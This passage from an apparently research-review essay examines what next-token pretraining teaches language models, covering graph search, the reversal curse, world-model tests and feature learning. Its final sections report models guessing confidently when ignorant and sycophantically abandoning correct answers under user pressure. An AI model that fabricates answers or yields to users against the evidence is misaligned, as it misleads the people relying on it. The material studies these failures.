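None of Frydenlund's changes worked reliably as the stars grew. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) found that transformers can learn to search graphs from suitable training examples, but that larger graphs remain difficult even for networks with more parameters. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) shows how a limit of the architecture can cause a network to learn a shortcut. It proves that a simplified transformer with L layers can work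 out which nodes are connected if no two connected nodes are more than 3^L steps apart, which is 9 steps for two layers. When most training graphs are within this limit, the network learns the general method. Training on larger graphs instead leads it to learn a crude rule based on how many edges each node has.

The network does much better when it has memorized the graph than when it reads the graph in the prompt. Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained transformers and Mamba on all the edges of one large star, along with the first node of 75% of its paths. On the remaining paths, the networks often predicted the first node well above chance, and in some cases perfectly, on stars with up to 50,000 nodes. The networks had no help from later nodes on the path, so predicting the first node on its own is not always too hard.

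The way the networks stored the edges seems to explain this. Nodes on the same arm ended up with similar vectors, so the network could choose the first node by finding the one whose vector best matched the goal's, without tracing the arm step by step. A table of neighbours would have fitted the edges just as well. In experiments on very small graphs, such a table took only two training steps to form, while the organized vectors took about 100. Noroozizadeh and colleagues could not fully explain why the networks went on to learn the organized vectors.

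The edge lookup in the original task resembles a vision shortcut because it solves most of the training task without the skill the designers wanted. It is most like the way jigsaw networks match neighbouring tiles by their continuous edges. But following a graph edge is also the correct way to continue a path. Unlike a network that relies on colour fringes, this one uses the right evidence for the later nodes, though it never learns how to choose the first. Vision shortcuts often show up only when the test images differ from the training images, whereas this failure appears on new graphs of exactly the same kind.

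Training objectives that cover more than the next token can help. Huang and colleagues reached 100% accuracy on stars with two arms by predicting two tokens at a time. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), however, only a model trained with an objective that ranks upcoming tokens solved a star with five arms perfectly.

### The reversal curse

If you learn that Daphne Barrington directed *A Journey Through Time*, you can also say who directed the film. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found that language models often cannot. They invented celebrities and trained GPT-3 on facts about them, with 30 rewordings of each fact. For some celebrities the name always came before the description, and for others the order was reversed. They then asked questions in both directions:

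| Order in training | Question in the same order (%) | Question in the reverse order (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7 | 0.1 |
| Name, then description | 50.0 | 0.0 |

The 50% is partly due to the scoring, which required an exact match, and this is harder for long descriptions than for names. On the reverse questions, which gave a description, the model assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random name from the same collection. Larger models, more data and extra facts stated in both orders did not help.

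"The Reversal Curse" also tested GPT-4 on real people. GPT-4 could name a parent for 79% of requests about 1,000 celebrities, but when given those parents' names, it identified the celebrity only 33% of the time, even with ten attempts at each question. This is weaker evidence, because nobody outside OpenAI knew how often each order of the names occurred in the training data, and GPT-4 may have learned to avoid answering questions about private individuals.

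The training loss explains much of the reversal curse. When the training text says "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*", the model has to predict the film from the name, but never the name from the film. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves for a simplified transformer that training only on the forward order leaves the weights for the reverse association at zero.

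Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested this explanation by changing which words a model had to predict. After ordinary next-token training, Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, scored close to 0% on reversals, although most of the other facts in its training data appeared in both orders. Training it to predict masked words raised its score, but only if the masks sometimes covered the name that the reverse question asked for. When they never did, accuracy fell to 0%, both in Gemma and in BERT, which uses the words on both sides of a gap. Even in the models that succeeded, a fact and its reverse had quite different representations, as if the model had stored two separate facts.

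The reversal curse is therefore not a shortcut in the sense used for images. The reverse question never comes up in training, so the model can't learn to answer it from an easy cue instead. The curse also doesn't accurately reflect the statistics of the data. People often state the same fact in different orders, so a perfect predictor that had read a sentence about Daphne Barrington would make her name at least somewhat more probable after the description.

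Reversing a sentence is not always valid, though. "Daphne is a director" doesn't imply that a director is likely to be Daphne. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that a test is fair only if the forward fact supports the reversed question. The questions about unique film directors meet this condition.

In *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, Wang and Sun (2026) attribute the curse to how transformers bind concepts. They overcame it with a design based on joint-embedding prediction, the approach behind I-JEPA, without reversing the training text or letting the model see later words. Their design changes both the architecture and what the model predicts, so the result doesn't show that the transformer alone is responsible. The experiments with BERT also show that seeing the words on both sides isn't enough to prevent the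 curse. The curse seems to be a limit of how these networks store facts, which appears when training never requires the model to predict a fact in the reverse order.

Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) note in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that the reversal curse persists even after training on trillions of tokens, because a few facts are very common and most are rare. A rare fact may appear in only one order.

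Reasoning before answering helps only partly. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen, 2026) taught new facts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, and then used reinforcement learning to train it to reason about them. It became much better at combining two facts, in some cases doing about as well as a model with all the facts in its prompt. It still couldn't reverse a fact directly, but it could propose a name, recall what it knew about that name in the original order, and check whether this matched the description. This raised its accuracy well above chance, though still far below that of a model with the facts in its prompt, because the checking was unreliable.

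*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) also lists reverse questions and rare facts among the likely causes of error, and suggests that extra computation while answering may help. Users will notice the reversal curse most with obscure facts, since training text usually states well-known ones in both directions. The curse also matters less when a model can search for a document, because even 2023 models could reverse a fact given in the prompt.

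### When the right answer is an unlikely sentence

*Embers of Autoregression* (2023), by McCoy and colleagues, argued that because language models learned by predicting text, they should do better when the correct answer is a probable piece of text. The researchers tested this on tasks with definite answers, such as Pig Latin, a children's game that rearranges the letters of each word, and shift ciphers, which move every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Decoding a shift cipher takes the same mechanical steps whether the hidden message is an ordinary sentence or a strange one.

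*When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) repeated the tests on o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering. o1 often did better than earlier models, especially at swapping articles such as "the" with the words before them, but probability still affected its performance. On shift ciphers, it was right 92% of the time for the most probable messages and 47% for the least probable. It also tended to use more tokens on improbable answers in all four tasks tested.

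A hypothetical example shows why a good predictor might behave like this. Suppose the cipher hides the word "dune", and the model's imperfect decoding favours "dune" over "done" by 20 to 1. If "done" is 50 times as common in such sentences, the combined odds are 50 to 20 in favour of "done", so the model will choose the wrong word 71% of the time. If its decoding improves until it favours "dune" by 1,000 to 1, it will choose the right word 95% of the time, even though "done" is still as common.

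Of the failures considered here, this one comes closest to faithfully reproducing the data's statistics. When the evidence is uncertain, giving weight to what people usually write reduces prediction errors on average, but it is a fault when someone wants an exact transcription of an unusual message. It also resembles a shortcut, because the model can get many answers right from its knowledge of common sentences without decoding every letter. But imperfect decoding is enough to produce the effect, so the effect alone doesn't show that the model has failed to learn the cipher.

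Reinforcement learning for reasoning did not remove the effect in o1. However, o1 dates from 2024, and newer models are much better at exact, step-by-step tasks, so we can't infer from its results how strong the effect is in 2026. In the invented example, a model that decoded better, or wrote a small program to decode the message, would show a smaller effect even if its knowledge of common sentences stayed the same.

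### Do easy cues starve harder patterns?

The evidence on order supports the first expectation. Models learn counts of single tokens before counts of pairs, and the statistics of short word sequences before more organized representations. Induction heads also appear early in training. A network can learn an easy solution first and still learn a better one later. The networks that memorized a star graph went on to organize its nodes after a lookup table could already have fitted the edges.

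The evidence on starvation comes mainly from the star task. Next-token training stayed at chance on stars, where the cue was available, but improved on branching trees, which lacked it. This comparison supports starvation, though the decisions in the trees were also easier. The experiment that trained on the first node alone gives more direct support, because it shows that the later nodes contributed almost nothing to learning the first.

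Frydenlund's results limit how far we can extend this to ordinary text. A network trained on star graphs failed when every example combined the easy cue with a long arm, but it could learn when some examples had shorter distances, even though the easy cue was still there. A large corpus contains problems of many lengths and levels of difficulty, including many solutions that people have written out step by step, so most skills probably have easier versions to start from.

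Bachmann and Nagarajan suspected that stories might be an exception. A novelist may decide on a twist first and then write the earlier chapters to prepare for it. A model trained on the finished book can predict the twist from those chapters, so it may learn little about how to plan them. Bachmann and Nagarajan did not test this, and Frydenlund considers extending their argument to complex tasks unfounded, or at least very limited. The experiments so far used small artificial graphs and mostly small networks, and they don't measure how often easy cues keep large language models from learning harder patterns in their training text.

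## Do language models learn more than the next token needs?

Researchers have often found more information in language models than predicting the next token seems to require. The second expectation was that models would retain such information only weakly, if at all, because the loss at each position depends only on the next token, so a model could discard everything in the context that has no bearing on that token.

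Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, describe a simple source of text that shows why a model might gain from keeping such information. The source prints a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, and starts again. Suppose a reader joins at an unknown point and sees two digits:

| Digits seen | Chance that the next digit is 0 (%) | Chance that the one after is 0 (%) |
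|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 50 | 100 |
| 1, 0 | 50 | 25 |

After "0, 1", the next digit is random and the one after it is 0. After "1, 0", the reader can't tell whether the source's fixed 0 or its fixed 1 comes next. The best prediction for the next digit is the same in both cases, so a network that treated them alike would predict that digit just as well, but it could do worse on the one after.

A reader's belief state is the probability it assigns to each state the source might be in. Shai and colleagues build on a proof about recurrent networks, which carry forward only a summary of the past. To predict as well as possible, such a network must preserve in that summary every distinction between belief states that matters for any future token. The argument is weaker for transformers, because they can look back at earlier tokens and recompute the belief state.

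To test this, the team trained small transformers on sources with three to five hidden states and used linear regression to look for the belief states in the activations. For one source, the ideal belief states form a fractal when plotted inside a triangle, and the regression recovered this fractal from the last layer. When the team shuffled which belief state went with which input, all the points collapsed to the centre, which showed that the fractal was not an artefact of the regression.

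Another source produced two random bits and then a third that depended on whether they differed. Many of its 36 belief states lead to the same next-token probabilities, yet the network represented them differently. Distances between its representations matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95) much better than differences in next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). But the regression recovered the belief states only from the activations of all the layers combined. The last layer, which only has to supply the next prediction, had lost many of the distinctions between them.

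These experiments show what the networks represented, but the team did not test whether the networks used those representations. A transformer can also solve the second task perfectly without representing belief states linearly, as someone showed by setting the weights of one by hand.

### Three ways to learn a feature

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, proposed two explanations for why activations at one position contain information about later tokens. The first is pre-caching, in which the network computes something useful only for later predictions. Training can encourage this because attention carries information forward from earlier positions, so the loss on a later token also adjusts what those positions compute. The second is breadcrumbs, in which the features that best predict the next token also help predict later ones.

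Wu and colleagues devised myopic training to tell the two apart. It stops losses at later positions from adjusting what earlier positions compute, but later positions can still use the earlier activations.

The first test used an artificial task. The network reads a series of random numbers and usually has to repeat the current one, but with probability p it has to give the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers instead. A small network can do this easily if it computes one sine at each position and adds them up later, but computing all ten at once is hard. With p at 0.3, the ordinary network's loss was 0.003 and the myopic network's was 1.03, not much better than the 1.26 for always answering zero. The ordinary network learned to compute the sines in advance even with p at 0.01, when any given sine has less than a 10% chance of being needed.

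Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, added a further explanation, circuit sharing. For a feature at a given layer and position, they split the training signal into three parts:

- **Direct learning** comes from the loss on the very next token.
- **Pre-caching** comes from the losses on later tokens, through attention to this position.
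- **Circuit sharing** comes from everything that bypasses this position. A transformer applies the same weights everywhere, so a computation that it learns because it helps in one place also runs in places where it has no use.

Together these make up the whole signal. Rofin and colleagues call a feature useless for the next token if an ideal predictor could predict that token without it.

They tested the idea on two toy tasks. In Majority, each sequence is ten random tokens from a vocabulary of three, followed by ten copies of whichever token was most common (or a mixture, if there was a tie). Keeping track of the most common token doesn't help the network predict the first half, because those tokens are random. In Conditioned Majority, the second half repeats the token that most often followed "A". In the natural solution, the network first marks each token that comes after an "A" and later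 counts the marked ones. The marks don't help with prediction until the second half begins.

The researchers blocked pre-caching with a form of myopic training, and blocked circuit sharing by giving the network separate weights for each half. Linear probes on the first half read the useless features worst when both were blocked, and restoring either one helped. The table shows how often the networks predicted the first token of the second half correctly:

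| Task | Ordinary training (%) | No sharing between halves (%) | No pre-caching (%) | Neither (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 100 | 100 | 100 | 96 |
| Conditioned Majority | 99 | 100 | 76 | 76 |

Without pre-caching, performance dropped only on the two-step task. That task required the network to store an intermediate result at a position where the result had no immediate use, and without pre-caching, training did not reward the network for storing it.

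### Which Othello squares does a model remember?

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each move turns over the opponent's discs that it traps. A transcript of a game lists only the squares played, so a network that predicts legal moves from transcripts has to infer the discs' colours. Earlier researchers used linear probes to decode the board from such networks and took this as evidence of a world model, an internal representation of the situation that produces the text.

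Rofin and colleagues trained a six-layer transformer on about five million random games. They counted an occupied square as useful if changing the colour of its disc would change the set of legal moves. Their probes were more accurate on useful squares than on useless ones in every layer, and the gap grew with depth.

To find out why, they trained the network again from the same starting weights, with the games in the same order. At every update they estimated how far each part of the training signal moved the representation of a square towards its final form. These are the 95% confidence intervals for the totals, in arbitrary units:

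| Part of the signal | Useful squares | Useless squares |
|---|---|---|
| Direct learning | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-caching | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Circuit sharing | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| All three | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

For useless squares, the interval for direct learning includes zero, so there is no sign that predicting the next move helped the network learn them. The intervals for pre-caching and circuit sharing are both above zero. Circuit sharing probably contributed more, which makes sense because a square that is useless now is often useful at another point in the game, and the same weights track it throughout. The combined intervals for useful and useless squares don't overlap, which fits the probes' greater accuracy on useful squares. Direct learning seems to account for most of the difference, since the intervals for circuit sharing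 overlap widely.

These intervals come from a single training run, so they don't measure how much the results would vary between runs. The researchers also measured only the 16 central squares, at every fourth move, and the estimates varied a lot during a game. Pre-caching may matter more than its small totals suggest, because when the researchers blocked it throughout training, the network predicted moves less well and the probes recovered much less of the board.

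### Pre-caching in ordinary text

Wu and colleagues also trained networks with GPT-2's architecture on passages of 64 tokens. The ordinary network reached a loss of 3.28, the myopic one 3.40, and one that could use only the current token 5.33. The myopic network therefore kept about 94% of the benefit of using earlier tokens, so most of that benefit must have come from breadcrumbs.

Researchers tested myopic training on Pythia, a family of open language models, using versions with up to 2.8 billion parameters. It hurt performance more in larger models, and the researchers concluded that pre-caching matters more in those models. But the models had already been through ordinary pretraining, so some of the increase may have occurred because larger models had more to relearn.

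Rofin and colleagues found a much larger gap between ordinary and myopic training in a much smaller network. On simple children's stories, their four-layer model reached a loss of 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training. One likely reason is that they blocked more of the training signal. In both versions of myopic training, later losses could not change an earlier position's activations. Wu and colleagues still let those losses train the weights that convert the activations into a form attention can use, but Rofin and colleagues did not. The two gaps are therefore not directly comparable.

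The myopic story model had a higher loss than the ordinary one but represented parts of speech and grammatical relations about as well, so simple grammar doesn't seem to need pre-caching. The clearest exception among the features tested was a token's position in the story, which the ordinary model learned in its middle layers mainly through pre-caching.

Retraining a large model twice would cost too much, so the team studied nearly 15,000 features that an automatic method had extracted from the activations of Gemma 2, a Google model with 2 billion parameters. They removed each feature in turn and compared the effect on the next token with the effect on later ones. Features related to code, mathematics and text structure were especially common at both extremes of this comparison. The experiment measures what features do in the finished model, so it is only indirect evidence of how training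 produced them.

They also trained linear maps to predict tokens further ahead from Gemma's activations. These maps relied less on features with mainly delayed effects than on those with immediate effects. So being able to decode upcoming words from a model's activations is weak evidence that the model has prepared for them. Neighbouring tokens often depend on the same things, such as the topic, which alone makes later words partly predictable.

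How far ahead a network computes also depends on its training data. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that in networks trained on text from an artificial grammar, the activations were informative mainly about the next few tokens. In networks trained to find long paths through a graph, they were also informative about much later tokens. But next-token training doesn't always teach a network to look ahead when the task requires it, as the star-graph failure showed.

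### Why a readable map can still be incoherent

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on routes between taxi pickup and dropoff points in Manhattan. Each text gave a start, a destination and a list of compass directions. Some models learned from the shortest routes, some from the shortest routes in simulated traffic, and some from random walks through the streets.

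The models did well on the usual measures of whether they had learned the city's layout. Nearly all their predicted turns were legal, and linear probes could usually identify which intersection a route had reached. However, legal moves are weak evidence that a model has learned the layout. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 cells high. A program that picks columns at random uses no information about the board, but almost all its moves are legal because the columns are rarely full.

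They therefore added two stricter tests. In the compression test, two routes reach the same intersection with the same destination, so the model should allow the same continuations after both. In the distinction test, the routes lead to different situations, and the model should identify the continuations that are legal after one but not the other.

| Routes used for training | Legal next turn (%) | Probe finds the intersection (%) | Compression (%) | Distinction (%) |
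|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100 | 91 | 10 | 20 |
| Shortest in simulated traffic | 100 | 92 | 5 | 24 |
| Random walks | 100 | 99 | 50 | 100 |

The street map that the researchers reconstructed from the random-walk model's routes included streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. Incoherence also affected performance. The shortest-route model normally completed 99% of its routes, but only 69% when the researchers replaced 1% of its turns with random legal ones, and 8% when they replaced 10%. The random-walk model still completed 97% when they replaced half of its turns.

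The distinction test is somewhat biased against models trained on shortest routes. It counts a turn as allowed only if the model assigns it more than 1% probability, and a good predictor of shortest routes should assign almost no probability to roundabout turns. (*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) proposes a test that avoids such thresholds.) But the threshold doesn't explain the shortest-route model's poor score on compression, because the best way to a destination doesn't depend on how the driver reached the current intersection.

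The training data made a similar difference in Othello. A model trained on random games passed both tests, while one trained on championship games did badly, although the two had scored about equally on older tests. Random games and walks include many legal moves that an expert or a taxi driver would never make, so training on them is probably more likely to make a model learn the full rules.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models use a world model when they learn something new. The researchers trained a transformer to predict the positions of planets in simulated solar systems, which it did almost perfectly, and then trained it further to predict the force on each planet. Its force predictions did not follow Newton's law, in which force depends on the two masses and the distance between them. When the researchers searched for a formula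 that fitted the predictions, they found a different and meaningless one for each of five samples of solar systems. The same search found the correct law every time for a comparison model that was given the masses, positions and velocities directly.

For Othello, the researchers gave each board a random label of 0 or 1, trained models on a few labelled games, and examined how they labelled other games. A model that represents games by their boards should give the same label to two games that reach the same board. On this test, where 1 is perfect, the pretrained transformer scored 0.70 and one without pretraining scored 0.71. The pretrained transformer was worse at telling different boards apart, scoring 0.62 against 0.84. All the pretrained models tended to confuse boards that allowed the same next moves. When the researchers trained one to output the whole board, it often made mistakes that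 left the set of legal moves unchanged.

The results of Rofin and colleagues help explain this. Direct learning gives a weaker signal for squares that don't affect the next move, so a model can hold information about the whole board and still generalize mainly from the legal moves. The tests also measure different things. A probe shows whether information is available in the activations, whereas the stricter tests show whether the model treats equivalent situations consistently or relies on the information when it learns a new task. The taxi models passed the probe test but failed the stricter kind.

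The theory behind belief states doesn't contradict these failures either, because it describes ideal predictors. Vafa, Chen and colleagues prove that a model recovers the street map if it identifies every legal turn perfectly, but a nearly perfect model is guaranteed very little. Shai and colleagues' networks came close to the lowest possible loss and had at most five hidden states to track, while the taxi models had to track about 21 million combinations of intersection and destination.

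The second expectation therefore holds in its weaker form. Language models keep information that the next token doesn't need, but they represent it less reliably, and some of it disappears by the last layer. By the standard set earlier, refuting the expectation would take information that helps predict no token in the training text. Useless squares and hidden states don't meet that standard, because both affect later tokens.

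### The middle layers again

The third expectation was that the last layers would specialize in predicting tokens and the middle layers would hold more general features. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) tested every layer of several language models, including Pythia, Llama 3, Mamba and BERT, on 32 tasks such as classifying and clustering texts. On nearly every task, some middle layer did better than the last one. The best layer was 2 to 16 points ahead on average, and it was often about halfway through the network.

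The best layer falls near the halfway point too regularly for chance to explain, although choosing the best of many layers after seeing the results slightly favours the middle ones, since there are more of them. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) reviews more evidence like this. In multilingual models, for example, the representations of different languages became more alike until about three quarters of the way through the layers, then diverged, presumably because the last layers have to produce words in a particular language.

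Skean and colleagues attribute part of the pattern to predicting text in order. In Pythia, the vectors for a prompt's tokens became much less varied in the middle layers, and this dip was deeper in larger models and grew during training. BERT, which predicts masked words, showed little of this dip. Among image models, AIM, which predicts the next patch, had a similar dip, and its best features were in the middle layers. In four image models with other training tasks, the features improved up to the last layer.

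The comparison with image models is not clear-cut, because one of the four was MAE, whose separate decoder leaves the encoder less need to specialize. BERT's middle layers also did better than its last layer, so predicting in order can't be the only cause. Still, the third expectation doesn't depend on this explanation, and it is the best supported of the three tested here. The growing gap between useful and useless Othello squares also fits it. But the 32 tasks did not test whether the last layer does especially well on tasks that amount to completing a sentence.

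### Equal loss, unequal features

The fourth expectation was that an equal or lower loss would not guarantee better features. The strongest evidence so far came from artificial grammars, where Liu, Xie and colleagues found transformers with nearly the same loss but different features. They also used text closer to real language, generated by Meta's language model OPT. There, a network with 235 million parameters kept getting better at judging whether a sentence answers a question after its pretraining loss had levelled off. They also cite earlier work in which deep, narrow transformers did better on later tasks than shallow, wide ones with the same loss.

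They acknowledge that a lower loss usually goes with better performance on later tasks, which is why developers rely on the loss. But in these experiments the relation changed with the architecture, size and training method, as expected.

Pretraining a model for too long can make it perform worse after fine-tuning. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) reports this effect in several models of different sizes and architectures. Its theoretical analysis suggests that the harm is greatest when the new task differs a lot from pretraining, and that limiting how much fine-tuning can change the model may not prevent it.

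This seems to conflict with the finding of Liu, Xie and colleagues that extra training improves features and that the better models are less sensitive to small changes in their weights. The overtrained models had become more sensitive. The results may differ because Liu, Xie and colleagues studied small models that had already reached almost the lowest possible loss on simplified text. The overtraining result is also only indirect evidence about features. It shows that an overtrained model's performance suffers more when further training changes its weights. Its features might still be as good as before when measured with a linear probe, which leaves the weights unchanged.

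## Does pretraining instill dispositions?

Most people use only language models that have been post-trained. When a model flatters a user or invents a date, its behaviour alone doesn't show which stage of training is responsible. We can credit a disposition to pretraining if base models already have it, or if it changes when researchers change only the pretraining.

The first test is hard to apply because a base model continues whatever document it receives, so it may agree with everyone in one kind of document and argue in another. Developers also often add instructions and answers to the last part of pretraining, known as mid-training, so a base model may already have learned from text much like post-training data.

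A disposition that comes from pretraining may be due to the objective or to the text. The objective is responsible if minimizing the next-token loss would produce the disposition on almost any large collection of human writing. If the disposition depends on which documents are used, with the same loss function, then the text is responsible. The remedies differ because developers can change the documents without changing the loss function.

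### Guessing when ignorant

Suppose the training text includes an obituary of someone who appears nowhere else, and the model has to predict the person's birthday. The obituary's writer knew the date and stated it. The model can do no better than give all 365 dates the same probability, for a loss of 5.90 if the date is one token. If it gave "date unknown" a probability of 90% and divided the rest evenly among the dates, its loss would be 8.20. So training teaches the model to admit ignorance as often as obituary writers do, however little the model knows. If someone later asks for a birthday it never saw, it will pick one of the 365 dates and be wrong 99.7% of the time.

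Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, turned this idea into a theorem. They imagined using a language model as a classifier that separates true statements from false ones, by calling a statement true if the model gives it more than a certain probability. They proved that

error rate of the model's text ≥ 2 × (error rate of the classifier) − (valid answers ÷ wrong answers) − δ

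Nobody can tell whether a birthday is correct without having seen it, so the classifier is wrong about half the time on unseen birthdays. Each person has 364 wrong dates and two valid answers (the right date and "I don't know"), so the second term is tiny. The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration, the difference between how often the model produces statements whose probability is above the threshold and how often such statements occur in real text. Training on the next-token loss pushes δ towards zero, because if δ were large, the model could lower its loss by scaling those probabilities up or down. The error rate on unseen birthdays must therefore be close to 100%.

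How often this happens depends on how many facts are rare. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The share of facts seen once can be used to estimate how often a new question will be about a fact the text never mentioned, using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. The errors therefore need not be about the birthdays that appeared once. The exact theorem subtracts correction terms, so for a perfectly calibrated model it guarantees an error rate of at least about 8% if the text contains a million examples of such facts, and about 18% if it contains 100 million.

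The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors, so the guessing doesn't come from false statements in the text. The proof also applies to any model that closely matches the distribution of its training text, whether or not the model predicts one token at a time. This makes guessing the clearest case of a disposition that comes from the objective. But the argument covers only arbitrary facts. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) points out that there is no statistical reason for pretraining to cause errors about arithmetic, or about facts that tend to appear more than once, such as the titles of books and articles, so invented references need another explanation.

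Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing after post-training because of how developers test them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, only one gave any credit for admitting uncertainty. They propose stating a penalty for wrong answers in the instructions. If the penalty is nine points, for example, answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90% likely to be right.

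A developer could therefore remove the habit, and Kalai and colleagues say that such errors are inevitable only in base models. Their example is a program that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database and answers "I don't know" to everything else. It never guesses, but it would poorly predict text in which human authors usually give an answer. They also cite evidence that post-training reduces some errors, such as repeating common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Post-training can therefore change which falsehoods a model produces, though these come from false statements in the training text rather than from guessing.

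Pretext research is consistent with base models' tendency to guess, though it did not predict it. A masked autoencoder must also fill in every hidden patch, even those that the visible patches do not determine. But vision researchers were interested in the encoder's features and had no reason to ask whether the decoder should have left some patches blank. The prediction that language models would guess came from the theory of calibrated forecasts.

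### Agreeing with the author of the prompt

If a document contains a question followed by "I think the answer is B", a good predictor should give B a higher probability, because people's guesses are often right and documents tend to be consistent. An assistant that changes a correct answer because the user suggested a wrong one is sycophantic, but a base model that does the same may just be predicting the document well.

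Early experiments gave conflicting results on whether base models side with the user. In 2022 Perez and colleagues at Anthropic gave models a short biography of a user with a particular opinion, then asked whether the assistant agreed with that opinion. Agreement rose steeply with model size and was about as common before reinforcement learning as after it. The blogger nostalgebraist (2023), in *openai api base models are not sycophantic at any size*, found this surprising, because nothing in the prompt indicates to a base model that the assistant will side with the user. On a similar test, two OpenAI base models agreed with the user about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for a model with no preference, and agreement did not grow with size. Some of OpenAI's instruction-tuned models agreed much more. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) found that both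 size and instruction tuning increased agreement in Google's PaLM models.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, explained much of the disagreement by measuring a model's confidence in its answer separately from how far a suggestion shifts its probabilities. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 and a wrong one 0.1, a difference of 1.8 in log-probability. A suggestion that shifts this difference by 2 towards the wrong answer will change the model's choice. If the probabilities had been 0.98 and 0.01, the difference would have been 4.6, and the same shift would not have changed the choice. Counting changed answers therefore understates how suggestible a confident model is.

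One study tested 13 versions of open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, including four base models, on multiple-choice questions. A wrong claim in the prompt moved every base model towards the wrong answer. A professor's claim moved the base models more than one from a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time", and the released models built from them nearly always ranked the sources in the same order. Post-training made the original answer's lead over the wrong one two to twenty times larger, so the released models changed their answers less often, even though in most families the claims moved them at least as far as they moved the base models.

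Much of this effect comes from mentioning B at all, not from trust in the source. Saying only that B was one of the options, without endorsing it, had between half and all of the effect of the professor's claim. In the base models, the professor's endorsement added only about one more unit of log-probability. Base models seem to rely more on the repeated letter, which is an easy cue, than on the source's credibility.

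Conversation gave a different result. After a model had answered correctly, Yao and colleagues replied that they didn't think the answer was right, without giving a reason or an alternative. The three base models that could take this test mostly kept their answers, apart from some that Qwen2.5 held loosely. The released models gave up more than half of their loosely held answers, and between 6% and 52% of their firmest. In the one family where the researchers could follow each stage, Tülu-3, the habit was strongest after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers. The next stage, which trains on people's or models' preferences between answers, weakened it. (OLMo-2 also has public versions of each stage, and there the habit grew throughout post-training, but its base model stopped answering with a letter and so could not serve as a comparison.)

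Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that many base models yield when a user disagrees with them. They followed 741 versions of 30 models through training. Each test described an action and asked whether it was wrong or acceptable. The researchers wrote the assistant's first verdict, then had the user either disagree or make a neutral remark. They measured yielding by how much more often the model dropped the verdict after disagreement than after a neutral remark. In most models, yielding appeared before post-training, which then increased or decreased it by a median of 11 percentage points.

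The two results can be reconciled. Huang and Cai supplied the verdict, whereas Yao and colleagues let each model choose its own answer, and a model is less likely to repeat an answer it would not have given. It also matters whether the user names an alternative. When the user in Yao and colleagues' test suggested a specific wrong answer, the Llama 3.1 base model switched to it about half the time, however large the lead of its original answer had been. So base models seem to withstand an objection that names no alternative better than a stated opinion, and post-training makes them give way to the objection as well.

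Huang and Cai's results also show how much yielding to a stated opinion depends on the training text. In OLMo-3 7B, an open model, yielding jumped from 24 to 59 percentage points within 2,000 updates of the start of mid-training, which introduced instruction data. The objective was still next-token prediction, so it can't explain the jump, although mid-training may have changed other settings too. In Apertus 8B, yielding stayed low until supervised fine-tuning. K2-Horizon 3.7B already yielded at its first public checkpoint.

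Post-training influences which questions a model gives in to pressure on more than pretraining does. Models with the same base but different post-training yielded on different questions. Huang and Cai predicted how strongly the released Tülu-3 8B would yield on each question, starting from its answers without pressure. Adding results from its own preference-training stage removed 85% of the remaining error, while adding results from a differently post-trained model with the same base removed 19%.

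Some evidence suggests that post-training strengthens a mechanism already present in the base model. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) located attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B that carry the user's stated opinion. The ten strongest of these heads in the instruction-tuned model had more than twice as much effect there as in the base model. This comparison exaggerates the difference because the heads were chosen for their strength in the tuned model. Across all the early heads, the effect was only about a third larger in the tuned model.

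Pretext research would have led us to expect that a network trained on prediction would use a suggested answer, because the suggestion is an easy cue, like the arrow stamped on photographs in the rotation experiment. But those experiments gave no reason to expect a professor's suggestion to have more influence than a stranger's. They also don't show whether a network would give way to an objection, because none of them included objections.

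### Taking on characters from the text

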